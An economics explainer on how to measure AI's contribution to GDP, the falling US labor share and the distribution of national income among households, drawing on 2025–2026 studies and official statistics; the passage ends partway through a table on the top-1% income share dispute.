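CitriniResearch's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a widely read scenario published in February, expresses the fear that AI output will benefit nobody. Written as a memo from June 2028, it imagines mass layoffs of office workers and unemployment of 10.2%. It uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Its example is a cluster of chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but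 doesn't buy consumer goods as they would.

Every sale has a buyer, and the buyer's money becomes somebody's income. In the scenario, a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Suppose its sales are $120 million in both cases.

| $ million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 70 |
| AI suppliers | 5 | 20 |
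| Company's profit | 15 | 30 |
| Sales | 120 | 120 |

All of the output still becomes someone's income. Employees lose 30, the company's owners gain 15, and the AI suppliers receive the other 15, which goes to their own staff, owners and suppliers.

It is harder to determine who buys the output. Imas assumes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that workers spend 90% of each additional dollar and owners spend 20%. For this company, if all the lost pay goes to owners, workers consume 27 less and owners 6 more, so consumption falls by 21. If other buyers, such as firms investing in data centers, purchase 21 more, GDP holds up but households get less of it. Otherwise sales fall, and the harm shows up as lower GDP.

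The scenario depends heavily on the first case. In it, GDP grows at mid-to-high single-digit rates while consumption, which is 70% of the economy, shrinks. If GDP grew 6% in a year and consumption fell 5%, investment, government purchases and net exports would together have to grow by about 32%. In the example, gross investment grows about 20% a year, which is already extreme. An economy could do this for a short time, but firms would be building capacity to serve customers who are spending less.

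Citadel Securities, a trading firm, published a rebuttal soon afterwards. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports the firm's argument that owners will reinvest, distribute or spend their profits, or pay tax on them, and that the scenario works only if labor income collapses and owners spend nothing. The accounting is right, and Furman's estimate that higher share prices have added as much to US GDP as the data center buildout also suggests that owners do spend. But profits that AI firms reinvest in each other's machines may not reach households for a long time. Circulating profits also don't guarantee higher wages. Lichtenberg's article mentions the "Engels' pause", the period of stagnant wages during Britain's Industrial Revolution.

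Imas works out how bad the second case could get. In his model, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 5% and prices fall by 30%, but people soon have enough of most goods, so they buy only a little more. GDP falls by almost half, even though the economy could produce far more than before. Adding investment to the model can prevent this fall in GDP, but only if investment rises from 15% to more than 50% of output. In the example economy, investment rises from 22% to 39%.

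Imas thinks GDP will probably not shrink, because labor's share of income would have to fall very far, people tend to find new things to want, and governments would probably step in first. He expects weak demand to slow AI-driven growth instead. He also warns against looking for the harm in GDP figures, because many people could lose most of their income while GDP kept growing. This is a better version of the ghost GDP claim, since it accepts that the output is real and somebody owns it, but recognizes that GDP does not show whether households will ever consume more because of it.

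### The AI economy as an island

Statisticians subtract intermediate inputs when they calculate GDP, which removes most of what AI firms sell to other firms and makes it hard to see how fast the industry is growing. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the industry's size separately, as the GDP it would have if all data centers and AI labs were on an island that traded with the human economy. Korinek also works at the institute of Anthropic, an AI developer, but he did this research in his academic posts.

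One estimate of the value of AI computing combines projections of how much power US data centers use with data on the chips inside them to calculate how many hours the chips run. Multiplying these hours by rental prices gives a value of $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Data on chip sales provide a rough check. The split between training models and running them for users (inference) is largely unknown, so the estimate assumes that each takes half.

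The island exports AI services, valued at 1.5 times the cost of the computing used to provide them, and imports electricity and labor. Training counts as investment in the island's own models. Chips also count as investment, but importing them offsets this.

| $ billion, 2025 | |
|---|---|
| AI services sold | 164.4 |
| Training of models | 109.6 |
| Electricity | −11.9 |
| Labor in AI services | −11.0 |
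| Labor in data centers | −0.4 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

This is about equal to the annual revenue of US airlines. Like ordinary GDP, it is a gross figure. Subtracting the depreciation of chips and models would lower it a lot, because much of the rent on a chip covers its loss of value. The 1.5 markup and the labor costs are rough guesses. Unlike revenue figures, the method has the advantage of counting free AI services, through the computing they use.

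AI GDP grew by about 145% in 2025 at current prices and by about 2,660% in real terms, after real growth of 2,600% the year before. Nearly all the difference between the nominal and real figures comes from the price index. Korinek and McKelvey track the price of processing a given amount of text with the cheapest model available at each level of performance on benchmark tests. This price fell by about 97% a year. Answers also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the price of a comparable answer fell by about 94% a year, and a dollar bought about 16 times as much as a year earlier. For training, they rely on an earlier estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year.

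The real figures are very sensitive to this index. In 2023 prices, AI GDP in 2025 comes to $31 trillion, about the size of the entire US economy. This overstates the value AI produced. The same benchmark performance would have cost that much at 2023 prices, but nobody would have bought it at those prices.

Benchmarks are only weakly linked to value for ordinary users too. Someone who paid a dollar for a summary last year and six cents this year has saved 94 cents, but they get 16 times the value only if they had a use for 16 summaries. The economics blog Conversable Economist similarly criticizes quality adjustment because it captures what a product can do, while more speed and power may be worth less and less to buyers. Imas gives the example of artificial light, whose real price fell by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s. People stopped needing more light long before they used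 40,000 times as much.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real US GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the quality gains had passed directly into final output, but they call these figures an upper bound. They don't claim that the error in GDP is large today, but they worry that it could become large. Better semiconductors and free websites were useful only as far as people had time to use them, which limited how much GDP could miss. AI that replaces workers might not face that limit. Its price could then fall more slowly, because buyers would compare it with wages rather than with last year's AI, and its growth could suddenly show up in GDP.

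The nominal figure is more useful for judging benefits to people, along with how much the island exports and what its owners do with the income. The 2,600% growth rate measures how quickly the industry's capacity is expanding, and analysts should not add it to GDP growth or treat it as a gain in living standards.

### What agencies should publish

US official statistics cannot yet answer these questions. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that no line in the US accounts identifies AI, so they have to estimate its effects indirectly. The 2025 SNA will add a line for AI software, but not for the chips, data centers and services around it.

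A satellite account, which tracks one area in detail without changing headline GDP, could cover all of these. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak outlined one for a federal advisory committee in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Korinek and McKelvey suggest including the value of computing, physical computing capacity and quality-adjusted output. Those figures would describe the industry's size. To show whether the industry benefits people, the account would also need the following.

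| Figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| AI firms' sales to each other, other firms, households, government and foreign buyers | Shows how much leaves the industry |
| AI firms' investment before and after depreciation, with training and imports separate | Shows how much lasting capital they add |
| Sales between firms that own shares in each other | Shows how much revenue depends on the sellers' own money |
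| AI firms' wages, taxes, dividends and retained profit | Shows how much income is paid out and how much is reinvested |
| Real output under at least two price indexes | Shows how much of the growth depends on the quality adjustment |

The split of sales by buyer is the most urgent of these. In the tax-return chain, it would show sales of 200 between AI firms and 120 to a household. In the chain that ended with a server, it would show sales of 320 between AI firms and none to anyone else, even though GDP is the same in both chains.

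Most of this information exists only inside companies. Carpinelli and colleagues point out that the largest groups don't separate AI from their other business in their accounts, and that several leading developers are private. The OECD's *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses patents, university programs and workforce data to estimate AI's share of existing investment figures for EU countries. This can show roughly where AI investment takes place, but not who buys from whom. Agencies would have to ask companies for that directly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* (2025) proposed that the US Census Bureau add questions on AI investment to its yearly business survey. The same survey could include questions about who the customers are and whether they share owners with the seller.

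## Splitting income between workers and capital owners

After measuring how much income residents keep, an analyst divides it between workers and owners of capital. The labor share is the part that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Economists usually call the rest the capital share, although in many official figures the rest also includes taxes on production.

Dividing both pay and output by hours worked shows what moves the share:

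labor share = pay per hour / value of output per hour

Workers' share of income falls whenever pay per hour grows more slowly than the value of what people produce in an hour, so it can fall even while pay is rising. It can also go up in a recession, if output falls faster than companies cut their payrolls.

### The official figures

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes the best-known US figure for the labor share every quarter. Its latest release, *Productivity and Costs* (December 8, 2026), puts the share at 52.7% for the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives the two previous record lows, 53.7% for the first quarter and 52.8% for the second, and compares them with 63.9% in early 2000. The 2000 figure comes from a 2017 BLS article, so later revisions may have changed it somewhat.

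Crosby describes the BLS figure as a share of GDP, but it covers only nonfarm businesses, leaving out government, nonprofits and owner-occupied homes.

A second figure covers the whole economy. Employees' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). If the fourth quarter is similar, 2026 will be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure is lower than the one from BLS because it includes housing, which employs almost nobody, and counts none of self-employed people's income as pay. These effects outweigh the inclusion of the government, which raises the figure because most of the government's measured output is the pay of its staff.

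The two figures also use different totals. BLS starts from the spending side of the accounts, which leaves out much of Nvidia's income. Adding the $140 billion that Epoch AI attributed to semiconductors in a rough check would lower the BLS share by about a quarter of a point.

Revisions can be larger than that. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) uses a labor share of 54.1% for the first quarter, but BLS lowered that figure to 53.7% in June, a revision about as large as the average yearly decline since 2000. A new record in a single quarter therefore shows little, but a fall of around 11 points in 26 years is strong evidence that the share has declined.

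Changes in the labor share are only part of the reason pay can lag behind productivity. Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose 2.4% and real hourly pay rose 0.7%. BLS adjusts pay for consumer prices, which rose about 3.5%, but adjusts output for the prices of what businesses produce. Labor costs per unit of output rose 1.8%. If businesses' own prices had also risen 1.8%, the labor share would not have changed, but real pay would still have grown more slowly than productivity because consumer prices rose faster than the prices of what workers produce.

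### Choices that change the number

A self-employed plumber earns a single sum that pays for her time, her van and her tools. Statisticians have to decide how much of it to count as pay for her work. Suppose an economy has income of 100. Employees earn 50 for 80 hours of work, the self-employed earn 10 for 10 hours, and businesses earn the other 40.

| Treatment of the self-employed | Labor share |
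|---|---|
| Count none of their income as pay | 50.0% |
| Split it in the same proportion as other income | 55.6% |
| Assume they earn the employees' hourly rate | 56.3% |
| Count all of it as pay | 60.0% |

BLS assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly rate as employees, while the 49.6% figure counts none of their income as labor income. Leaving it out hid part of the long decline in labor's share, because many Americans gave up their own farms and shops for paid jobs during the twentieth century. Their earnings then counted as employees' pay, which raised the measured share even if they earned no more than before.

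The reverse happens when companies replace employees with contractors. Crosby reports that the Trump administration proposed a rule in February 2026 that would make this easier. If employees' pay in the example fell by 5 and contractors' fees rose by 5, the 50% would drop to 45%, while the 60% would stay the same. The BLS method is less affected by this, but when the incomes of partners in law firms or consultancies grow faster than employees' pay, it treats the excess as capital income, even if it is mostly a reward for their work. Many owners of small companies can also choose whether to take their earnings as salary or profit, and taxes affect their choice.

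Looking only at corporations avoids most of the problem, because corporations have no proprietors. In the nonfinancial corporate sector, labor costs per unit of output fell 0.8% over the year to the third quarter, while profits per unit rose 18.7%. So the way BLS treats the self-employed does not fully explain the recent shift toward profits.

**Stock-based pay.** US statisticians take most of their wage data from employers' payroll records, so shares generally count as pay when employees gain full ownership of them, and options when employees exercise them. Suppose a company grants its staff shares worth 10, which become theirs three years later, when the shares are worth 30. Measured pay from the grant is zero until the staff own the shares, and then 30. Spreading the original value over the three years would give about 3.3 a year. Any rise in the share price after the staff own the shares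 is a capital gain, which national income excludes.

During a boom, companies grant more stock than employees collect, so the measured labor share is too low. It can jump later, when employees collect the stock, even if no one's job has changed. This matters for AI because AI developers pay heavily in stock, and employees at private companies often cannot sell their shares for years. Correcting for this delay would raise the labor share, but most of the increase would come from the pay of a small number of highly paid people.

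**Depreciation.** Both official figures divide pay by a gross total. If output is 100, pay is 55 and depreciation is 15, the labor share is 55% of gross output and 64.7% of net output. If depreciation then rises to 20 and nothing else changes, the gross share is still 55% but the net share is 68.8%, because owners must spend more of their income replacing equipment. Heavy spending on chips that lose value quickly will therefore tend to make the net share fall by less than the gross share. The net share is better for judging who receives income they can consume, but it depends on how long the chips are assumed to last.

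**Software and research.** Suppose a company has sales of 100 and pays its staff 60, of which 10 goes to programmers who write software for the company itself. Statisticians used to treat the programmers' pay as a running cost, so output was 100 and the labor share was 60%. They now count the software as investment, which raises output to 110. Pay is still 60, so the labor share falls to 54.5%.

BEA's rule changes for software and research both lowered labor's share in this way. Statisticians revised earlier years too, so the share did not drop suddenly, but it fell more over time because companies were spending a growing part of their budgets on software and research. Counting data and AI models as assets will have the same effect. If the company spends 10 on software every year and its old software loses 10 in value, net output is back to 100 and labor's net share is 60%. The net share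 therefore removes the distortion when this spending is steady, but not when it is growing quickly, as it is now.

GDP and gross domestic income include imputed rent, the rent homeowners would pay for their own homes. Suppose an economy produces 90 outside housing, pays workers 50, and has 10 in actual and imputed rent that requires no labor. The labor share is 50% with housing and 55.6% without it. If rents double, the share with housing drops to 45.5% and the share without it does not change. Workers who rent are worse off, but their employers are not taking a larger share of what they produce. The BLS labor share excludes owner-occupied housing, so homeowners' rising imputed rents cannot explain its long decline.

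### Whether AI is lowering the share

Most of the decline in labor's share of income came before modern AI. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites BLS data showing that the US labor share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out. These figures probably cover a somewhat different part of the economy from the headline series, but both declined. Research summarized in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) finds that the worldwide decline began in the early 1980s.

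Autor and Kausik list five groups of explanations that economists have proposed. Each one would leave different traces.

| Explanation | How it could lower the share | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Older technology | Machines and software take over tasks | Industries that invested most in equipment |
| Globalization | Companies move labor-intensive work abroad | Industries that compete with imports |
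| Market structure | Sales shift to large firms that need few workers | National share falls more than the typical firm's |
| Weaker unions | Workers win less of the profit | Industries that lost the most union members |
| Demographics | Aging reduces the number of new firms, and older firms pay out less | Countries and regions that aged fastest |

Several of these explanations are probably true at once, and some overlap. For instance, software can help a company grow large, and a company can weaken a union by threatening to move abroad.

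The gap between productivity and pay also has short-term causes. In Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics attributes the recent jump in productivity to investment in equipment and research, and to people staying longer in their jobs and getting better at them. The investment explanation overlaps with AI, since a lot of the equipment is for data centers. Kathy Bostjancic of Nationwide adds that pay is growing but inflation is reducing its value. She expects companies to pass on the productivity gains eventually.

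AI is now used widely enough that it could affect how income is split between workers and capital owners. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* cites a Census Bureau survey from the winter of 2025–26 in which 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, reported using AI. In a separate survey, about 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work.

AI can also lower the labor share without replacing any workers. Suppose the rest of the economy keeps producing 1,000 and paying workers 540, while a new AI industry produces another 100 and pays its staff 10. The labor share falls from 54% to 50%, although no worker has lost a job or taken a pay cut. Something similar may be happening in the United States, where a few chip and cloud companies earn very large profits with relatively few employees. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter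 and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The release doesn't show how much of this came from AI.

Researchers compare places, industries or occupations with different exposure to AI to isolate its effect. This cancels out whatever affects all of them equally, such as interest rates.

The model for regional comparisons is a 2020 study of industrial robots by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which compared local labor markets in the United States. According to *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, they found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

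*AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI, with data going back to 2000. It finds that each doubling of AI innovation in a region lowers the region's labor share by 0.5% to 1.6%, and estimates the resulting loss at 0.09 to 0.31 percentage points from an average of 52%. A doubling would lower the share by 0.3 to 0.8 points, so the smaller estimate presumably reflects how much AI innovation actually grew. High- and medium-skilled workers lose the most, mainly through lower wages. Low-skilled workers also earn less, but a small rise in employment partly makes up for it. A follow-up paper (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2026) finds that AI lowers the wage costs of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers by nearly 7% on average.

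This is the most direct evidence that AI lowers the labor share, and the effect is small. Even at the upper estimate, AI innovation would have to double about 12 times, a 4,000-fold increase, to explain the whole decline in the US labor share since 2000. The study measures where people invent AI, which may be a poor guide to where companies use it, and much of its data predates today's language models. The effects of widespread use could be considerably larger than the study's estimates.

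Comparing occupations gives a less clear answer. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) compares employment in the same US occupation across industries that use AI to different degrees, allowing for each industry's overall growth. It tests whether occupations that mainly carry out tasks, rather than judge the results, did worse in industries with more AI. The estimate for 2022 to 2025 suggests they did (−0.16), but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five even if AI had no effect. Comparing only industries within the same sector gives an estimate close to zero (0.03).

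Even a stronger result would be hard to interpret, because the paper shows that sectors with more firms using AI also use more cloud computing (a correlation of 0.92) and specialized software (0.90). The data therefore cannot easily separate the effects of AI from those of digital technology in general. Employment alone doesn't determine the labor share either, since a company could keep all its staff and still pay them a smaller part of what it earns.

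All these designs miss effects that AI has everywhere at once. If AI makes services cheaper across the country, workers in every region gain, but a regional comparison shows only that some regions did worse than others. A study that compares a chip company's customers with each other also misses the company's extra profit, which may come from customers in every region.

Better evidence would require data linking companies' use of AI to their payrolls and value added, starting several years before adoption. Researchers could then check whether the labor share there was already falling, and separate changes inside companies from the shift toward companies with few employees. For now, there is good reason to think AI is pushing the labor share down a little, but no good evidence that it caused most of the fall.

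### Why a falling share need not lower pay

Automation has two opposite effects on pay. Companies need fewer people for the tasks machines take over, but cheaper production makes them want more of everything else, including people for the remaining tasks. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) gives separate conditions for the labor share and for wages. Both conditions depend on how easily firms can substitute AI for workers, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and labor becomes 10% more expensive relative to AI, firms will use about 20% more AI relative to labor.

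In the model, more AI lowers the labor share if σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only if σ is above 1/α, where α is the share of income that goes to ordinary capital such as buildings and machines. If α is a third, more AI raises wages while lowering the labor share for any σ between 1 and 3. In the paper's main case, 10% more AI raises wages but cuts the labor share by about 1%, from 53% to about 52.5%.

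Autor and Kausik argue that a lower labor share would raise average wages in all twelve rich countries they study. Pay per hour equals the labor share times output per hour, so if automation reduces the share by 1% and raises output per hour by 2%, pay rises by about 1%. They estimate that each 1% fall in the US share raises wages by 2.4%, and that the decline in the share accounted for about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

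These estimates deserve little weight, because they depend on the units used to measure capital. When σ is close to 1, as they find for the United States, their formula for the percentage change in pay when the labor share rises by 1% is roughly

1 − λ ln *k*,

where λ is the labor share and *k* is capital per hour worked. With a share of 60% and $250 of capital per hour, this is −2.3, close to their estimate. But $250 is also 0.25 thousand dollars, and with *k* at 0.25 the formula gives +1.8, so that a falling share would lower pay. The result changes because they hold productivity constant while the labor share varies, and what that means depends on the units. The more general point, that pay can rise while the share falls, doesn't depend on this formula. Autor and Kausik also say that it would fail if companies' market power caused the decline, since workers would then lose part of their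 pay without any gain in output.

### Restrepo's model of full automation

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) covers the most extreme case. Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that people develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computers. He also assumes that computing capacity grows without limit but is finite at any given time, so using computers for one job means not using them for another.

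This gives human work a value even when machines can do all of it. If replacing an accountant takes 10 units of computing, then employing her frees 10 units for something else, and competition sets her pay at what those 10 units can produce. Once machines do at least some of every kind of work, total output is

*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing capacity, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is what one unit of computing produces. Workers receive *A* × *H*, so the labor share is *H* / (*Q* + *H*). As *Q* grows, the share goes to zero, but pay does not.

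Suppose that *A* is 1 and *H* is 100, and that workers without any computers would produce 80.

| Computing capacity | Output | Total pay | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before AGI) | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

Workers as a group are 25% better off than before AGI in each of the last three rows. They gain nothing as output rises fiftyfold from the second row to the last.

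Restrepo proves that total pay cannot fall below its level before AGI. If a representative 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way, they would make 1% of the old output. Under competition, the rest of the economy would lose output equal to their pay. If that pay were less than what they could make in the zone, moving them would raise total output, which is impossible if markets already employ workers where they add the most to output.

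Restrepo also considers work that the economy can grow without, such as live performance and hospitality. Companies may never automate it, because the computing is worth more elsewhere. People could keep these jobs, but their pay would be limited, since companies would automate the work if workers cost more than the computing needed to replace them.

The proof assumes that labor and computing are the only scarce inputs. If people also need land and energy, those working in the zone without AI have to compete with data centers for them, and pay could fall. Restrepo answers that total income from work, land and other scarce resources would still rise, because people own the land just as they own their labor. But workers who own no land, such as many renters, could still lose income. The proof also assumes competitive markets, so it would not hold if a few companies controlled most of the computing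 and could set prices.

It also applies only to workers as a group. If computing is the bottleneck, total pay rises throughout the transition and each skill's pay changes gradually. If the bottleneck is knowing how to automate a task, companies automate each task as soon as they can, and pay can jump up or down. Workers whose tasks are still hard to automate earn a premium, and they lose it suddenly when companies automate the last of those tasks. Total pay can also drop for a time.

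The labor share may take a very long time to get close to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second and that all existing computers together can perform about 10^21. At the lower estimate, a billion people perform 10^25 operations per second, 10,000 times as many as those computers can. If machines needed as many operations as brains to do the same work, computing would have to grow 10,000-fold before the labor share fell to half. Machines may need far fewer, in which case the share would fall sooner and human work would be worth less.

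The labor share alone is a poor measure of harm. In the model's table, the share falls from 100% to 1% while total pay rises, so an analyst also needs the level of real pay. A low share still matters because workers whose labor is no longer essential have less bargaining power, governments that rely on taxing wages have to find the money elsewhere, and people's incomes depend much more on who owns the capital.

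### The labor share in the example economy

In the example economy, workers' pay rises from 540 to 570, an increase of 5.6% over five years. How far the labor share falls depends on what it is a share of.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' pay | 540 | 570 |
| Share of GDP | 54.0% | 40.7% |
| Share of net domestic product | 64.3% | 53.8% |
| Share of net national income | 64.3% | 57.0% |

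Workers' share of GDP falls by 13.3 points, but their share of net domestic product falls by 10.5 points, because depreciation takes up more of GDP in year 5. If depreciation in year 5 were 400 instead of 340, workers' share of net domestic product would be 57.0%, so uncertainty about how long chips last could change that share by about three points.

Net domestic product is the better total for comparing workers with all capital owners, including those abroad. By that measure, owners' income rises from 300 to 490, or 63%. Net national income leaves out the 60 that goes abroad, so it is better for comparing workers with owners who live in the country, whose capital income rises from 300 to 430, or 43%.

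The choice of income measure also affects how much workers seem to have missed out on. If pay had kept its share of GDP, it would be 756 in year 5, which is 186 more than it is. To keep its share of net domestic product, pay would have to be 111 higher, and to keep its share of net national income, only 73 higher. The 186 overstates what owners could have paid, because they need part of it to replace worn-out equipment.

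These figures don't show AI's effect on workers, which depends on how fast pay would have grown without AI. At 1% a year, pay would have reached 568 by year 5, so AI has made workers as a group slightly better off. At 2% a year, it would have reached 596, so AI has cost them 26 a year, even though they earn 30 more than before.

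## Assigning national income to households

Workers in the example economy gain 30 a year and resident owners gain 130, but these totals don't show which households get the money. Many people both work and own shares, and the best-paid workers tend to own the most. To trace the gains, statisticians build distributional national accounts, which divide all of national income among households or adults.

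The only income to divide in the example is pay and residents' capital income. The richest of the ten households receives 25% of the pay and 70% of the capital income, and the other nine share the rest.

| | Year 0 | Year 5 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richest household | 345 | 443.5 | 29% |
| – from pay | 135 | 142.5 | 6% |
| – from capital | 210 | 301 | 43% |
| Other nine households | 495 | 556.5 | 12% |
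| – from pay | 405 | 427.5 | 6% |
| – from capital | 90 | 129 | 43% |
| Net national income | 840 | 1,000 | 19% |

GDP grows by 40%, but the combined income of nine out of ten households rises by only 12%. The richest household receives 98.5 of the additional 160.

The richest household's share of total income rose from 41.1% to 44.4%, although neither pay nor capital income became more concentrated. This household receives 70% of capital income and 25% of pay, and capital income grew faster than pay. Each percentage point of national income that moves from pay to capital adds 0.45 percentage points to its share.

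### Choosing the income, the unit and the ranking

The analyst first has to choose which income to divide among households. BEA's *Distribution of Personal Income* divides personal income, which covers what people receive from work, property and government benefits. The economists Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman instead divide national income, which includes the profits that companies keep.

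National income can also be divided before or after taxes and government spending. *Real-Time Inequality* (Blanchet, Saez and Zucman, 2023) uses three versions, each of which adds up to national income. Factor income is what people earn from work and capital. Pretax income subtracts contributions to pensions and to unemployment and disability insurance, and adds the benefits from those programs. Posttax income subtracts the remaining taxes and adds all other government spending, including defense. A fourth version, disposable income, adds only cash and near-cash benefits. It doesn't add up to national income, but it is the closest of the four to what a household can spend or save.

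If a woman loses a job that paid 50 because of AI and receives 20 in unemployment benefits, her factor income falls by 50 and her pretax income by 30, ignoring her social insurance contributions. Factor income is the measure to use for AI's effect on earnings, because the other versions of income mix that effect with the government's response.

The next choice is whose income to compare. BEA uses households and divides each household's income by the square root of its size, because people who live together share costs. Piketty, Saez and Zucman use adults aged 20 and over and split a married couple's income equally. Gerald Auten and David Splinter, two government economists who dispute their results, use tax units, meaning the people on one tax return.

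The unit of analysis, such as the tax return or the individual, can change the result even if everyone's income stays the same. Auten and Splinter (2019), in *Top 1 Percent Income Shares*, give falling marriage rates as one reason estimates differ. When fewer couples marry, the same number of people file more tax returns, so the top 1% of returns covers more people.

The share of income at the top also depends on whether households are ranked by total income or by income adjusted for household size. Suppose an economy consists of a single person who earns 60 and a family of four that earns 100. The family ranks first by total income, with 62.5% of it. Dividing by the square root of household size leaves the single person at 60 and lowers the family to 50, so the single person ranks first, with 54.5% of adjusted income. Auten and Splinter rank people by adjusted income but add up unadjusted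 income, which would give the top household 37.5%.

### Assigning each kind of income

*Nowcasting Distributional National Accounts for the United States* (Cornwall and Gindelsky, 2024) describes how the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) splits personal income into about 75 components and assigns each one to households separately. Most of the information comes from a yearly supplement to the Current Population Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks households about their income. Surveys cover the richest people poorly, so BEA corrects wages and business income at the top with tables from tax records. It also uses a separate survey of household finances to help allocate imputed interest, and a machine-learning algorithm to estimate who receives Medicaid and food aid.

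BEA then scales every component to match the national total. If surveyed households report 60 in dividends and the national accounts show 90, each household's dividends go up by half. This assumes that everyone underreports in the same proportion. Suppose the richest household received 50 but reported 20, while the others together received 40 and reported all of it. Scaling gives the richest household 30 and the others 60.

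Checking that the incomes assigned to households add up to national income catches income that an analyst has left out or counted twice, but not income assigned to the wrong people. Social Security is easy to count twice, because one person's payroll tax pays for another person's pension. Piketty, Saez and Zucman count the pension in pretax income and leave out the tax, while Auten and Splinter count the tax and leave out the pension.

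Accounts that begin with tax returns have a larger gap to fill between reported income and national income. *Measuring Income and Income Inequality* (Clarke and Kopczuk, 2025) reports that the share of US national income on individual returns fell from 70% in the late 1970s to about 60%. The missing items include employer-paid health insurance, earnings in retirement accounts and retained profits. A shift of income from wages to capital would probably widen this gap, because people pay income tax on most wages but not on most capital and business income.

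The effect of adding missing income is easy to calculate once somebody has decided who gets it. If the income already assigned totals *Y*, the missing income totals *S*, and the top 1% has a share *h* of *Y*, its new share is

*h* × *Y* / (*Y* + *S*) + *s* × *S* / (*Y* + *S*),

where *s* is the amount by which the top 1%'s income rises, as a fraction of *S*, after ranking everybody again. With *Y* at 90, *S* at 10 and *h* at 18%, the new share is 19.5% if *s* is 33%. If *s* is also 18%, the share doesn't change. Assuming that unseen income follows the same pattern as visible income therefore adds no information, and Clarke and Kopczuk point out that making this assumption throughout would defeat the purpose of using national accounts.

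### Why retained AI profits can disappear

Suppose residents own an AI company that earns 100 after depreciation and tax. It pays 10 in dividends and spends the other 90 on data centers, and its shares rise in value by 500.

| | Personal income | National income |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends | 10 | 10 |
| Retained profit | 0 | 90 |
| Higher share price | 0 | 0 |

Neither total includes the higher share price, whether or not the owners sell. Only national income includes the 90. But if the company were a partnership, all 100 would count as its owners' personal income. Blanchet and colleagues prefer national income partly because a company's choice of legal form doesn't affect it.

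The difference could be large during an AI boom. Suppose companies in the example economy retain none of residents' capital income in year 0 but 100 of the 430 in year 5, and nothing else separates the two totals.

| Growth, year 0 to year 5 | National income | Personal income |
|---|---|---|
| Richest household | 29% | 8% |
| Other nine households | 12% | 6% |
| All | 19% | 7% |

Measured by personal income, the boom looks small and almost evenly spread, with the richest household's share rising only from 41.1% to 41.5%. Personal income is still a useful measure, because the 100 hasn't reached any household's bank account, and the owners of a company that never pays out may never be able to spend it. But retained profits give their owners wealth and control over what the companies build next, so a distribution that leaves them out would miss a large part of who gains from AI.

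According to BEA, the top fifth of households received 52.8% of personal income in 2024 and an estimated 52.7% in 2025. The rich may still have gained from the AI boom, since BEA doesn't count the profits that companies used to build data centers, or the rise in share prices.

### The dispute over the top 1%

Researchers who include retained profits in household income must decide which households the profits belong to. Clarke and Kopczuk know of no US data that link ordinary corporations to their individual owners, so researchers have to guess from other information. This is one of several guesses behind the best-known dispute in the field.

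*Income Inequality in the United States* (Piketty, Saez and Zucman, 2026) estimates that the top 1% received 19.0% of pretax national income in 2019, while Auten and Splinter estimate 13.8%. After taxes and government spending, the figures are 15.1% and 8.8%. The pretax estimates were only 1.4 percentage points apart in 1979, so the two teams disagree mainly about how much inequality has grown. According to Brookings' *Measuring income inequality*, the top 1%'s share after taxes rose from 9% in 1960 to 15% in 2019 in one set of estimates, and from 8% to 9% in the other.

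Both teams agree about the income that appears on tax returns. The top 1%'s share of that income, excluding capital gains, rose from 8.0% in 1979 to 17.6% in 2019. They disagree about income that tax returns don't show. Six components explain about 70% of the 2019 gap between their estimates.

| Component | Size (% of national income) | To top 1%, Auten and Splinter | To top 1%, Piketty and colleagues | Effect on gap (points) |
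|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partnerships' excess depreciation | 2.2 | 11% | 65% | 1.2 |
| Tax evasion | 4.6 | 11% | 28% | 0.8 |
| Consumption taxes | 6.6 | 7% | 19% | 0.8 |
| Untaxed income of S corporations | 1.7 | 28% | 56% | 0.5 |
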